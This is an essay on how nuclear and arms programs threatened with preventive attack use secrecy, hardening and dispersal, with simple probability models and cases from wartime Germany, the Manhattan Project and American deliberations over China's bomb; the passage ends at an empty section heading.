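# Secrecy, Hardening and Dispersal: How Weapons Programs Under Threat of Attack Protect Themselves

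## What secrecy, hardening and dispersal protect, and what each costs

A nuclear weapon takes years to build, which gives a state's enemies time to decide whether to bomb the program. A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop a state from getting a weapon it does not yet have. Governments that fear one have three main ways to protect a program. Secrecy keeps an attacker from knowing that a site exists, where it is or what it does. Hardening, mostly with rock, soil or concrete, makes a site difficult to destroy even when an attacker knows where it is. Dispersal spreads the work over several sites. The problem dates back at least to the bombing of German industry in the Second World War, and it arose again with the strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026. It may also come to matter for AI projects that depend on very large data centers.

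Dispersal differs from redundancy, which means having more sites for the same task than the program needs, so that it survives the loss of one. A program scattered across a whole country has no redundancy if each site does something the others cannot.

Planners of nuclear forces use nearly the same methods. International Security's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 policy brief by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, lists hardening, concealment and redundancy as the strategies states have relied on to help their arsenals survive a first strike. A finished arsenal has options that a weapons program lacks, though, because missile launchers and submarines can move to avoid attack and a uranium plant cannot.

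Strengthening one protection tends to weaken another. Outsiders notice or identify a site by its signature, meaning any trace it gives off, such as excavated rock, power lines, heat or traffic. Hardening works against secrecy because tunnelling leaves spoil, the excavated rock and soil, outside the site. Dispersal requires more people and shipments, which also reveal the program. A government that puts secrecy first has to keep the work small, which usually makes it slow.

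### What an attacker is after

An attacker can target a program's sites, its equipment, the material it has already produced and the people who know how to run it. Attacking any of these gains time, because a state that still wants the weapon can usually rebuild. Israel's campaign against Iraq's Osirak reactor shows that a single attacker may try several of these targets. According to *Osirak Redux?* (Raas and Long 2006), Prime Minister Menachem Begin wanted to put off an air raid as long as he could. In the meantime the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, allegedly sabotaged the reactor's cores before the French could deliver them and killed Iraqi nuclear officials. This gained Israel some time. In October 1980 the Mossad reported that the reactor would be running by the following June, and Israeli aircraft bombed it on June 7, 1981.

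A state can make bomb material by two main routes, and the route determines which sites matter most. On the uranium route, engineers mine and mill ore, convert the uranium into a gas and then enrich it, which means raising the share of uranium-235. Power reactors need about 5% uranium-235, while the usual threshold for bombs is 90%, according to Raas and Long. Enrichment plants commonly use hundreds or thousands of fast-spinning machines called centrifuges. On the plutonium route, plutonium forms in uranium fuel as a reactor burns it, and a reprocessing plant then separates the plutonium from the spent fuel.

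An attacker does not need to hit every site along these routes. Raas and Long, writing about Iran in 2006, thought that Israel could not hope to destroy all of the country's nuclear sites and cut the target list to three "critical nodes": the conversion plant at Esfahan, the enrichment plant at Natanz, and the heavy-water plant and future reactors at Arak. They reasoned that getting the material is the hardest part of making a bomb, so losing these places would set Iran back furthest. They left out the power reactor that Russia was building at Bushehr because a bomb program could do without it. Their picture of Iran is twenty years old, but the same reasoning applies to other weapons programs.

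A compute-heavy AI project consists of data centers full of AI chips, the power and cooling that keep the chips running, and the people who write and run the training software. "Compute" means the chips' calculating capacity. The project produces a set of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Unlike plutonium, weights are stored as files that anyone who holds them can copy.

### One site

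Suppose an attacker finds a site with probability *q* and, if it finds the site, destroys it with probability *d*. The site then survives with probability 1 − *qd*. The values of *q* and *d* below are illustrative and are not estimates for any real site.

A secret site in an ordinary building, with *q* at 0.3 and *d* at 0.95, survives with probability 0.715. A site deep in a mountain but visible from above, with *q* at 0.9 and *d* at 0.3, has almost the same chance, 0.73. A site that was both secret and deep, with *q* and *d* both at 0.3, would survive with probability 0.91, but digging it would leave spoil that could reveal it.

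Because *q* and *d* multiply, lowering one helps little when the other is already low. Lowering *q* by 0.1 raises the soft building's chance of survival by 0.095, but the buried one's by only 0.03. A state that has buried a facility therefore has little reason to keep hiding it, at least while the depth still protects it.

How long depth protects a site depends partly on the attacker. According to the brief by Lieber and Press, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance in 2017, mostly because accuracy improved. If the attacker knows the silo's position (*q* = 1), its chance of surviving one warhead drops from 0.91 to 0.10 with no change to the silo itself. These figures are for nuclear warheads and don't directly show how well a tunnel would withstand conventional bombs.

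Analysts disagree about how reliably conventional bombs can destroy hardened targets. Raas and Long (2007), in the journal version of *Osirak Redux?*, conclude that precision weapons can reliably attack hard and deeply buried targets, so an attacker is limited mainly by not knowing where the sites are. In the model's terms, *d* is near 1 everywhere and only *q* matters. Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, reject the general claim that locating a target is enough to ensure its destruction. They point out that jamming, air defenses and bad weather all reduce accuracy, and that a conventional bomb has to hit a hardened target directly. Even the GBU-57, a very large American penetrator (a bomb built to travel through soil, rock or concrete before it explodes), has the explosive power of only 3 to 5 tons of TNT. However, they are arguing for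 nuclear weapons that would destroy every enemy warhead, and a preventive attacker who wants a few years' delay can accept a lower standard. The safest reading is that *d* varies a great deal with depth and with the bombs available, and that a known site in an ordinary building is unlikely to survive. Sixteen unguided bombs, at least eight of which hit the dome, destroyed Osirak.

### Two sites

If the state builds a duplicate of its secret site, and the attacker finds each site independently of the other, the state loses both with probability 0.285 × 0.285, or about 0.081. At least one survives with probability 0.919, which is slightly higher than for the ideal site that was both secret and buried.

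The second site brings more staff and traffic. If these raise *q* to 0.45 at each site, the figure falls to 0.817, still above the 0.715 of a single site. On these assumptions, *q* would have to pass 0.56 before the second site did harm. The second site also costs money that could have gone into protecting the first. *Protection vs. redundancy in homogeneous parallel systems* (Levitin and Hausken, 2008) treats this division of the budget as a problem in its own right.

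These calculations depend heavily on the assumption that the two plants are discovered independently. If they share a supplier or exchange shipments, finding one may well reveal the other. Suppose that a single discovery, with probability 0.45, reveals both. The attacker then has to destroy two soft buildings, which succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.95, so at least one survives with probability 0.594. The state is then worse off than if it had built only one plant. (In this version, the duplicate is a net loss once *q* rises from 0.30 to 0.32.) If each site instead has its own 0.45 chance of discovery and either one leads the attacker to the other, the attacker finds both with probability 0.70, and the chance that at least one survives falls to 0.371.

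Engineers call this problem common-cause failure, which the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, defines as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, has concluded from power plant operation that such failures contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems, because they can defeat the redundancy that designers put in. People can also defeat redundancy. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards at nuclear facilities may increase the risks they are there to reduce. In *How a System Backfires* (2008), Ghaffarzadegan lists Sagan's three mechanisms as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation, and finds support for two of them in a simulation. This work supports the mechanism, but none of it concerns hidden weapons plants or provides a value for *q*.

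So far both sites have done the same job. If they do different jobs and the program needs both, then both have to survive, and with the original secret site's numbers the probability of that is 0.715 × 0.715, or 0.511. With three such sites it is 0.366. Splitting one plant into two such halves helps only if each half is much harder to find than the whole. Each would need a *q* of about 0.16 or less, down from 0.30, just to match the single site's 0.715.

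Hausken (2007), in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, studies the same contrast with an attacker and a defender who both choose where to spend. Duplicate sites form a parallel system, and sites that are each indispensable form a series system. A component survives with probability *t*^*m* / (*t*^*m* + *T*^*m*), where *t* is the defender's spending on it, *T* is the attacker's, and *m* sets how strongly an advantage in spending affects survival. If both sides spend equally on every site, each site has an even chance of surviving, so a parallel system of two sites survives with probability 3/4 and a series system of two with probability 1/4. The defender of a series system has to protect every component because the attacker can disable the system by destroying any one of them, whereas disabling a parallel system requires the attacker to destroy them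 all.

Real programs mix the two patterns. Iran in 2006 was working on both routes to bomb material, so an attacker who shut down the uranium route would still have had to deal with the plutonium route at Arak. The uranium route needed both conversion at Esfahan and enrichment at Natanz, so in principle losing either site would have stopped it. A stockpile makes the later step less dependent on the earlier one. Iran had already produced 40 to 45 tons of the gas that feeds centrifuges, and Natanz could have run without Esfahan until that gas ran out.

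Hausken also finds that, other things equal, a defender does better with duplicates at every step than with two complete, separate chains. The soft-site numbers give the same ranking. With two steps and two sites for each, the program survives with probability 0.844 if any site can feed any other at the next step, and 0.761 if the chains stay separate. But Hausken assumes that components are independent, and for secret sites the ranking depends on that assumption. If the discovery of any site exposes every site connected to it, the separate chains survive with probability 0.741 and the cross-connected network with probability 0.247.

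### Leaks and delay

Part of the risk of discovery grows with the number of people who know the secret. If each of them has a probability *p* of giving it away in a given year, on purpose or by accident, and people leak independently, then the chance of at least one leak among *N* people is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in 10,000, a staff of 400 has a 3.9% chance of at least one leak a year, and a staff of 7,000 has about a 50% chance.

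The value of *p*, one in 10,000, has some empirical basis. It lies between the lowest and highest estimates in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), which examined how long a faked moon landing could have stayed secret. Grimes estimated *p* from three real secrets that came out: the PRISM surveillance program of America's National Security Agency (at most 30,000 people, six years); the Tuskegee study, in which health officials withheld penicillin from men with syphilis (6,700 people, 25 years); and faulty forensic work at the FBI (500 people, six years). He assumed that the probability of failure had reached at least one half by the time each secret was exposed, and solved for *p*.

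| Leak risk per person per year | 400 people, one year | 7,000 people, one year |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 in a million (lowest estimate in Grimes) | 0.2% | 2.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.9% | 50% |
| 2.45 in 10,000 (highest estimate in Grimes) | 9.3% | 82% |

That is a wide range, and the estimates are rough in both directions. Grimes counted whole organizations as if everyone in them knew, which pushes *p* down, and he could only use secrets that failed, which may push it up. His formula also differs slightly from the simple one because it caps expected leaks at one a year. With *p* at one in 10,000, it gives 7,000 people about a 40% chance of a leak instead of 50% (for 400 people the difference is trivial). Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, later fixed the formula for groups that grow or shrink; the results for a constant staff did not change. Despite these problems, his observation still holds that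 secrets probably last more because few people hold them than because those people are unusually discreet. Only people who understand what they are working on count toward *N*, so a government can lower *N* by telling most of the workforce very little.

Delay adds exposure in the same way. A program with a 10% risk of discovery each year, whether from leaks, satellites, inspectors or luck, has a 41% risk over five years and 65% over ten. At that rate, the secret site's *q* of 0.3 corresponds to about 3.4 years of work. If the work takes ten years, the site's probability of survival falls from 0.715 to 0.38.

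Staying small is therefore a weaker defense than it seems. In the simple formula, 400 people working for ten years are as likely to leak as 4,000 working for one (33% in both cases), because only the total of person-years matters. If a bomb takes a fixed amount of labor, going slowly does not reduce the chance of a leak and gives outsiders nine more years to look. The comparison somewhat understates the crash program's risk, since its 4,000 people still know the secret after the year ends. A small program also draws less power and needs fewer trucks, which may lower the yearly risk of detection from outside enough to offset the extra years, but the formula cannot determine whether it does.

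### Outside the formula

The model's largest omission is repair. It counts a site as either destroyed or intact, but a real state can dig out its machines and start again, so what matters is how many months it loses. Allowing for repair makes dispersal look better than the series arithmetic did, because a program that loses one of three necessary sites stops but still has two-thirds of its plant and only one part to rebuild.

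Attackers can also come back. If they raid three times, with the same *d* each time and independent results, the buried site's chance of survival falls from 0.73 to 0.41. The secret site's falls only from 0.715 to 0.70, because its survival depends mainly on not being found. A long campaign therefore favors secrecy over depth, unless the attacker uses the extra weeks to search. Air defenses lower *d*, but a missile battery beside an anonymous warehouse could raise *q* by drawing attention to it.

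The model also assumes that an attacker who finds a site always strikes it. Intelligence services more often have suspicions than certainty, and governments hesitate even when the evidence is good. Begin's government began debating an attack on the Iraqi reactor in 1977 but did not attack until 1981. His deputy and the head of the Mossad were strongly opposed. Adding a third factor, the chance that the attacker goes ahead, would capture some of this. If that chance is one half, the secret site's chance of survival rises to 0.86. Formal models of the attacker's decision, however, treat going ahead as a choice that responds to what the defender does.

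That factor includes fear of retaliation. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, notes that no crisis between a small nuclear power and a great power capable of a first strike has ended in a disarming attack on the smaller state's weapons. He credits this mainly to conventional deterrence, then to alliances, norms and geography. Those smaller states already had nuclear weapons, whereas a state still working on its first bomb cannot threaten nuclear retaliation and must rely on its conventional forces and allies to deter an attack.

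## German arms plants and the Manhattan Project, 1940–1945

Fear of retaliation did not protect German arms plants in the Second World War, because the Allies were already at war with Germany and bombed whatever they could find and reach. Many of the targets were already producing weapons, so these raids were not preventive strikes, but German engineers had the same options of hiding, burying and scattering their work, and they tried all three. Much of the evidence on how they fared comes from the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947). The Survey was a team of American civilians and officers who followed the Allied armies into Germany, inspected bombed plants, collected production records and questioned the people who had run the war economy.

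### Launch bunkers in France

In 1943 German engineers began building a huge concrete installation in a forest near Watten, in northern France, intended to launch V-2 rockets at England. The V-2 had a range of about 210 miles. British reconnaissance photographs showed the excavations that May, according to *Operation Crossbow*, a history by Britain's National Collection of Aerial Photography. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the American official history, says the site puzzled Allied intelligence.

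In a British assessment held by The National Archives, the writer noted that the buildings seemed designed to handle large quantities of liquids. He reasoned that nobody would put a chemical plant so close to British airfields if it could go anywhere else, so the site probably had to do with an attack on Britain. He recommended bombing it as soon as possible. American bombers attacked on August 27, 1943, when the Allies still did not know the site's exact use, according to the American Air Museum.

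According to NCAP, 185 aircraft took part, and the raid was timed on the advice of Sir Malcolm McAlpine, a civil engineer, who had recommended striking after the Germans had poured the concrete and before it hardened. The Germans abandoned that part of the site and carried on with a smaller building beside it. They cast its thick roof first and then jacked it up so that crews could work underneath.

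At Wizernes, a few miles away, the engineers also built the roof first, a concrete dome about five meters thick on top of a chalk hill, and then tunnelled into the hill below. Bombs did little damage to the dome, but in July 1944 very heavy British bombs brought down so much of the surrounding chalk that the Germans gave up. They never launched a rocket from either site.

Finished concrete was much harder to destroy. American bombers attacked the German submarine pens from late 1942 until June 1943, but their bombs did not penetrate the 12-foot roofs, according to *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1987), a reprint of the Survey's summary reports on Europe and the Pacific. The bunkers in France were vulnerable because they spent months under construction, visible and not yet hardened, within easy range of the enemy.

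The Germans also changed how they launched the V-1, a small pilotless aircraft that carried about a ton of explosive. They had planned to use fixed ramps, which the Allies called "ski sites", and nearly 100 of these were under construction when large-scale bombing began in December 1943. The US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that together they could have launched more than 1,000 flying bombs in a day. The Allies put all of them out of action, and the Germans replaced them with simpler sites. The V-2 crews eventually abandoned bunkers and fired from portable equipment that they could easily camouflage. They could do this because rockets can be moved away from the factory, but it did not protect the factory itself.

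### From Peenemünde to Mittelwerk

The Germans developed the V-2 at Peenemünde, a research station on the Baltic coast chosen because it was remote. In July 1943 Hitler ordered the rocket into series production at a projected 2,000 a month. The RAF bombed Peenemünde in August, and the program's managers were soon told to move production underground.

By the time of the raid on Peenemünde, the designs for both V-weapons were already well advanced. The US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that the bombing delayed the V-2 by perhaps two months, but noted that opinions varied. A design fault caused a longer delay. Early in 1944 about 80% of the rockets that the Germans fired were bursting in the air, and engineers needed three months to correct the problem. In June Hitler cut the planned output to 156 rockets a month until they had solved it.

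The new plant, Mittelwerk, was in a hillside near Nordhausen in central Germany. Its great advantage over Watten was that most of the digging was already done. A private company had begun the tunnels in 1936, and the government had been storing oil and other supplies there. Two main tunnels, each more than a mile long, ran under 140 to 200 feet of rock, with 47 cross tunnels between them. Railway tracks led inside, so workers could load finished weapons out of sight. Workers began installing tools in September 1943, production began in early 1944, and the plant was ready for full-time work in August.

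Georg Rickhey, the plant's director, estimated that it made 850 rockets in December 1944, but Speer's armaments ministry recorded 618 for that month and a peak of 700 in January 1945. Total production was 5,951 by the ministry's figures. This was well short of the original plan, but the plan had also changed, and Rickhey put the later goal at 900 a month. He also thought that the hundredth rocket took 17,000 hours of labor and the thousandth took 7,500, so work in tunnels could become more efficient with practice.

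Allied aircraft never attacked Mittelwerk directly, and the Survey doubted that even a well-executed raid would have had more than a temporary effect. The planners also wanted three sources for each component made elsewhere, any two of which could meet the whole demand. They failed to arrange this for the pump and turbine unit, which came from a single factory at Jenbach in Austria. Allied intelligence never discovered how much depended on that factory. Mittelwerk also drew its electricity from two power stations about ten miles away. Bombing elsewhere reduced V-weapon output by about 20% by causing shortages of sheet metal and problems with shipping. Production ended when the transport system failed in April 1945.

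Mittelwerk's V-weapon lines used about 3,100 Germans and 6,000 slave laborers, whom the SS held in a camp by the tunnel entrance. The Survey called conditions there intolerable and the death rate high, but gave no total. Historians now generally estimate that about 60,000 prisoners passed through the Mittelbau-Dora camps, which supplied labor for the tunnels and the construction sites around them, and that about 20,000 of them died. Many of them died from digging and building rather than from assembling rockets. By the Survey's count, the roughly 1,000 V-2s that landed in the London area killed about 2,700 people.

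### How the aircraft industry scattered

German aircraft makers began the war with some protection. Their plants stood in open country across central Germany, and each consisted of several separate buildings. They also had far more capacity than they used, although nobody had planned this as a defense against bombing. Most plants worked a single shift, so if the Allies had destroyed half the industry, the rest could in theory have made up the loss by working two.

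In 1942 the Air Ministry finished a study on dispersing the whole aircraft industry, but the High Command disliked its defensive character and manufacturers thought it wasteful. The general order to disperse came only in February 1944, when American bombers with fighter escorts were attacking targets deep inside Germany. Karl-Otto Saur, who ran the emergency staff for fighter production, planned to split 27 main aircraft plants into 729 small ones, of which about 300 existed by the end of the war. Engine makers split 51 plants among 249 locations between April and August 1944.

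Aircraft output rose during the dispersal. The German air force accepted 25,527 aircraft in 1943 and 39,807 in 1944, and monthly production roughly doubled between February and July 1944, when the bombing was heaviest. Much of the rise came from decisions that managers had made before the dispersal. They had ordered materials for a large expansion in the autumn of 1943, and raids on final assembly plants had left unfinished parts piling up. Saur's staff got these parts assembled by imposing a 72-hour working week, providing extra rations and threatening to send plant managers to Dachau. Aircraft also got smaller as production shifted from bombers to fighters, so aircraft counts somewhat overstate the recovery, but their total weight almost doubled too.

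Duplicate production lines helped when bombs hit something important. In May 1944 raiders destroyed Focke-Wulf's only source of tail assemblies, at Posen. The committee in charge of that aircraft model took identical parts from the reserves of two other manufacturers and kept the assembly lines going until Posen's work restarted at scattered sites. Cross-connections of this kind do well in Hausken's model, and this one worked because the firms built to common patterns.

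Dispersal also confused Allied intelligence. For the first half of 1943, the Allies estimated total German aircraft production at 2,030 a month, close to the real figure of 1,985. A year later they estimated 1,870, while the Germans were building 2,811. For single-engine fighters, the estimate was about 40% of the true number. Part of the error came from relying on photographs, which showed wrecked roofs but not the machine tools beneath them. Analysts assumed that a ruined building meant lost production, but the tools had often survived. Still, the US Strategic Bombing Survey found that intelligence worsened after the industry dispersed and that the Allies did not know where many important plants were.

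The small wooden factories that Messerschmitt built in forests hid best of all. One near Augsburg had 21 buildings under the trees, with green roofs, and 845 workers who assembled parts of the Me 262 jet fighter. The Allies did not find the exact location of any such plant, though they did spot the finished jets beside the highway that served as a runway, and destroyed many of them. Messerschmitt gave the Survey a comparison between one of its forest plants and one of its underground plants:

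| | Forest factory at Gauting | Underground plant at Kematen |
|---|---|---|
| Productive floor space | 60,000 sq ft | 27,000 sq ft (45,000 planned) |
| Construction time | 2 months | 10 months, still unfinished |
| Cost | 700,000 marks | 4,076,000 marks |
| Working time lost to raids | 50 hours a month | none |

The tunnel cost about thirteen times as much per productive square foot as the forest plants. This comparison makes the forest plants look slightly too good, because the Germans built only a few and used them only in the last months of the war, so the Allies had little time to learn what to look for.

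### What dispersal cost

Karl Frydag, who headed the industry's main committee, estimated that dispersal required 20% more workers, including people to move materials, inspect parts and chase late deliveries. Such indirect workers rose from just over 40% of the workforce to more than 50%. The industry had too few competent managers and inspectors for so many sites, and each site needed its own tools and stock of materials. Junkers spent about 50 million marks on dispersal, and moving its engine production into the Nordhausen tunnels set it back three months.

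A German worker produced about 1.5 pounds of airframe a day in the summer of 1943 and 1.4 pounds in July 1944. The working week grew from 50 or 60 hours to 72 over the same period, so output per hour must have fallen more than daily output. Productivity dropped substantially after July. American plants were 20% to 40% more efficient than German ones between 1941 and 1943 and about 110% more efficient in 1944, partly because the American plants had improved so much.

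The US Strategic Bombing Survey put lost production from July 1943 to December 1944 at about 18,000 aircraft, compared with 53,000 built, and attributed about half the loss to direct damage and half to the effects of dispersal. It also thought that without dispersal the industry would probably have lost at least as many aircraft to bombs. On these figures, dispersal saved roughly as much production as it lost. The estimate is uncertain, because the Survey's staff got it by subtracting actual output from official German plans, and they believed the plans were achievable partly on Frydag's word. Elsewhere they complained that the German officials they questioned were eager to justify themselves.

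The worst weakness, dependence on the railways, took longer to appear. Before the war a Messerschmitt plant could make most of an airframe in one place. By 1944 the parts of one aircraft might come from workshops several hundred miles apart, and all of them had to arrive before anyone could finish it. Duplicate workshops protected each step, but every step now depended on the same railways, which the Allies were bombing heavily by the autumn. This shared dependence produced the common-cause failure from the earlier arithmetic on a national scale. The small plants kept producing airframes, engines and parts after final assembly had begun to run short.

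Underground plants also depended on power, water and transport links that bombers could hit. Daimler-Benz moved part of its engine production into a gypsum mine at Neckarelz, where damp damaged the machine tools and falling rock killed workers. In March 1945 bombers attacked a railway bridge nearby. They did no serious damage inside the mine but hit its power cables, water supply and access road, as well as the railway. The company's officials concluded that without its own power, water, forge, foundry and assembly lines, "working underground is a hopeless undertaking".

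Germany got nearly all of its aviation fuel from a small number of vast synthetic oil plants that could not easily be broken up and dispersed. The plants were producing 316,000 tons a month when the Allies began bombing them in May 1944, and only 17,000 by September. Hundreds of thousands of men worked on repairs, dispersal and new underground plants. The largest plant, Leuna, was partly running again about ten days after the first raid, so the Allies kept bombing it, 22 times in all. It averaged 9% of capacity from the first attack until the end of the war.

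The attacks on ball-bearing plants show how much repeat raids mattered. About half of Germany's output came from around Schweinfurt, and after the American raid of August 1943 production there fell to 35% of its earlier level. The Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers in a second raid in October and stayed away for four months. German officials seized every stock they could find, dispersed the machines and redesigned equipment to use fewer bearings, removing up to 80% of those in airframes. The Survey's summary report in *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* found no evidence that the attacks had a measurable effect on essential war production. It dated the full recovery of output to the autumn of 1944, whereas the aircraft report said production was almost back to normal within three months. Stocks and redesign may therefore have protected war production more than rapid repair did.

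### Where historians disagree with the Survey

The Survey attributed German resilience to a great deal of slack in the economy, because Hitler had planned for short wars and did not fully mobilize until after the defeat at Moscow. The historian Richard Overy disputes this, arguing that Germany was already preparing for a long war in 1939 and that wasteful management kept output low. The disagreement affects how much credit dispersal deserves, though both accounts imply that the aircraft industry had a lot of unused capacity that better management could draw on in 1944.

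The economic historian Adam Tooze also disputes the Survey's finding that British raids on cities before the autumn of 1944 did not substantially affect war production. He argues that the 1943 attacks on the Ruhr disrupted steel and components badly enough to halt the growth of armaments output for months. If he is right, the industry's survival looks less impressive, since the aircraft makers were drawing on stocks that the raids had already begun to deplete. Historians disagree much less about the final phase of the war. Alfred Mierzejewski's work on the German railways supports the Survey's view that the attack on transport was decisive, especially because the railways carried the coal that the rest of the economy depended on.

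### The Manhattan Project

The American program to build an atomic bomb relied far more on secrecy. Its main sites were beyond the range of German bombers, so they had little need of rock or concrete for protection. The program's workforce peaked at roughly 130,000 in 1944, most of them construction workers. The uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, eventually drew around 300 megawatts, about 1% of the electricity generated in the United States. Hanford, in Washington State, produced plutonium, and a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs.

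The project could not have hidden these places from a camera overhead, but it hid their purpose, mainly by keeping its own people ignorant. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge, wanted each person to know only what the job required. Most workers at Oak Ridge learned what they had been making when the news of Hiroshima broke in August 1945. In the earlier leak formula, *N* was therefore much smaller than the project's huge workforce.

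Restricting what each group knew created a safety risk and delayed the work. At Oak Ridge, staff who handled enriched uranium did not know that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. The physicist Emilio Segrè noticed the danger on a visit from Los Alamos, and the project had to teach the plant's staff enough physics to keep them safe. The US Navy had been developing a simple enrichment method, largely cut off from the army's project. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, did not realize until the spring of 1944 that this method could provide partly enriched uranium for the Oak Ridge plants. Groves then had a plant built in a hurry, and the method helped, though it could have helped sooner.

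Opinions differ on how much the rules delayed the work overall. Leo Szilard, one of the physicists who had first pressed for an American bomb, thought they had slowed it badly. Groves believed they kept scientists from wandering into each other's problems. Oppenheimer got a partial exception for Los Alamos, where scientists could discuss the whole design with one another.

Soviet intelligence penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its security. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, also spied there, and George Koval spied at Oak Ridge. All of them had legitimate access, so fences and censorship did not stop them. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design.

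In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Germany, which the Manhattan Project had been set up to beat and which might have attacked it, never learned how far the Americans had got. But the project's secrecy failed against the Soviet Union, an ally that used what it learned to build its own bomb.

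### What planners concluded

By the end of the war the German leadership had turned away from dispersal. Ernst Heinkel, the aircraft manufacturer, thought Saur had taken it much too far, and the High Command wanted to bring production back together under protective cover. Steel and cement had run short, and two concrete factories, each of about a million square feet with walls and roofs 20 to 30 feet thick, were half finished when the war ended.

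The US Strategic Bombing Survey agreed that dispersal became self-defeating once transport failed, but also found that it had made the aircraft industry almost impossible to destroy by direct attack. Its staff thought the Allies should have attacked earlier stages of production, such as engine plants and the few shops that made crankshafts, propeller blades and special castings. An attacker who understands a program well enough can look for bottlenecks like Jenbach.

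The Survey's July 1946 report on the Pacific war applied these lessons to the United States. It estimated that an atomic bomb multiplied the destructive power of a single aircraft by a factor of 50 to 250, and it assumed that a few attackers would always get through. It recommended a mixture of stockpiles, dispersal and special construction for the most important parts of industry, rather than moving everything underground. It also warned that a country could carry out such a program satisfactorily only in peacetime. Germany had finished its dispersal study in 1942 but did not act on it until February 1944.

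## China's inland factories and America's missile shelters, 1960–1981

The United States did little about the Survey's advice to spread out its industry in peacetime, but in 1964 China began doing something very similar on an enormous scale. Its government had reason to worry, because American officials had been discussing attacks on its nuclear plants, and in 1969 Soviet officials hinted that they were considering the same.

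### What Washington could see

Mao Zedong ordered a full-scale effort to build a nuclear bomb in January 1955. Between 1958 and 1960, work began deep in the interior on a fuel plant at Baotou, an enrichment plant at Lanzhou, a plutonium reactor at Jiuquan and a test site at Lop Nur. The government announced none of this, and even people inside the program used code names or dull titles, such as "Plant 404" for Jiuquan. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct what the Americans knew and what they considered doing about it.

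Distance protected the sites until satellites could photograph them, because American U-2 spy planes had trouble reaching them from the available bases. CORONA, the main American series of photographic satellites, had flown only two successful missions by December 1960, but it flew 24 more between January 1961 and June 1963. One of these missions photographed Lop Nur in December 1961, though nobody in Washington yet recognized it as a test site.

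Analysts found the plants easier to see than to understand. They assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as every other country's had. In March 1963 a U-2 photographed the fuel plant at Baotou, which made a compound needed for enriching uranium. Analysts concluded that it contained a plutonium reactor, apparently because it looked like a French one. They also underrated Lanzhou, which enriched uranium by pumping it as a gas through a long series of compressors. American officials thought the building could hold about 1,800 of the 4,000 compressor stages required for bomb-grade uranium. Lanzhou produced its first satisfactory highly enriched uranium in January 1964.

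In August 1964, satellite photographs showed a tower at Lop Nur, and the CIA's analysts concluded that the site could be ready within two months. But they didn't expect a test before the end of the year because they thought China wouldn't have enough plutonium. China tested its bomb on October 16. Debris collected by American aircraft showed that the bomb used uranium, which surprised the Atomic Energy Commission.

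### Why Kennedy and Johnson did not attack

President Kennedy took the idea of a preventive strike seriously. William Foster, his arms control chief, remembered him thinking aloud about sending an anonymous airplane to destroy the Chinese facilities, since "they've only got a couple". In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the program or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou without being shot down.

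In December, the military chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing. It required so many sorties that they suggested looking into a nuclear attack on the same targets.

In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the most careful study of whether to attack China's nuclear facilities. He pointed out that the United States might not have found all the targets. Even a successful attack would delay China by perhaps four or five years, and China would probably rebuild underground, behind stronger air defenses. It might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia. Johnson had already argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power, so he saw little to gain from taking these risks. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, thought such analysis understated the problem. But on September 15 he and the other senior advisers recommended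 against an unprovoked attack, and President Lyndon Johnson, then campaigning for election, agreed.

It is hard to say how much China's secrecy contributed to this decision. The Americans' mistakes about Lanzhou made the bomb look further off than it was and drew attention to the wrong place. Baotou came up repeatedly as a target for raids, but an institute near Beijing supplied ten tons of the uranium gas that Lanzhou needed, and the CIA did not know about that work. A raid that wrecked Baotou might well have left the October test on schedule. An attacker can know exactly where a site is and still misjudge what it can do, as the Americans did with two of the main plants they had photographed.

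### The Soviet threat

Khrushchev made his own threat on the day Johnson's advisers met. Replying to Mao's remarks about the border, he said the Soviet Union would defend it by all means, including "up-to-date weapons of annihilation". Burr and Richelson describe this as the first Soviet nuclear threat against China.

The danger was greater in 1969. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River in March, and in August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. The Nixon administration indicated that it did not want such a war. The Soviet and Chinese prime ministers met in September and agreed to hold talks, but the Chinese leadership was frightened enough to leave Beijing for a time in October.

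Soviet planners depended less on satellites than the Americans had, because Soviet engineers had helped to plan several of the Chinese plants before Moscow recalled the engineers in 1960. China could not hide those plants from the Soviet Union. By 1969 China had also tested a hydrogen bomb, so a Soviet attack would have been an attempt to disarm a small nuclear power, too late to be a preventive strike in the strict sense.

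### The Third Front

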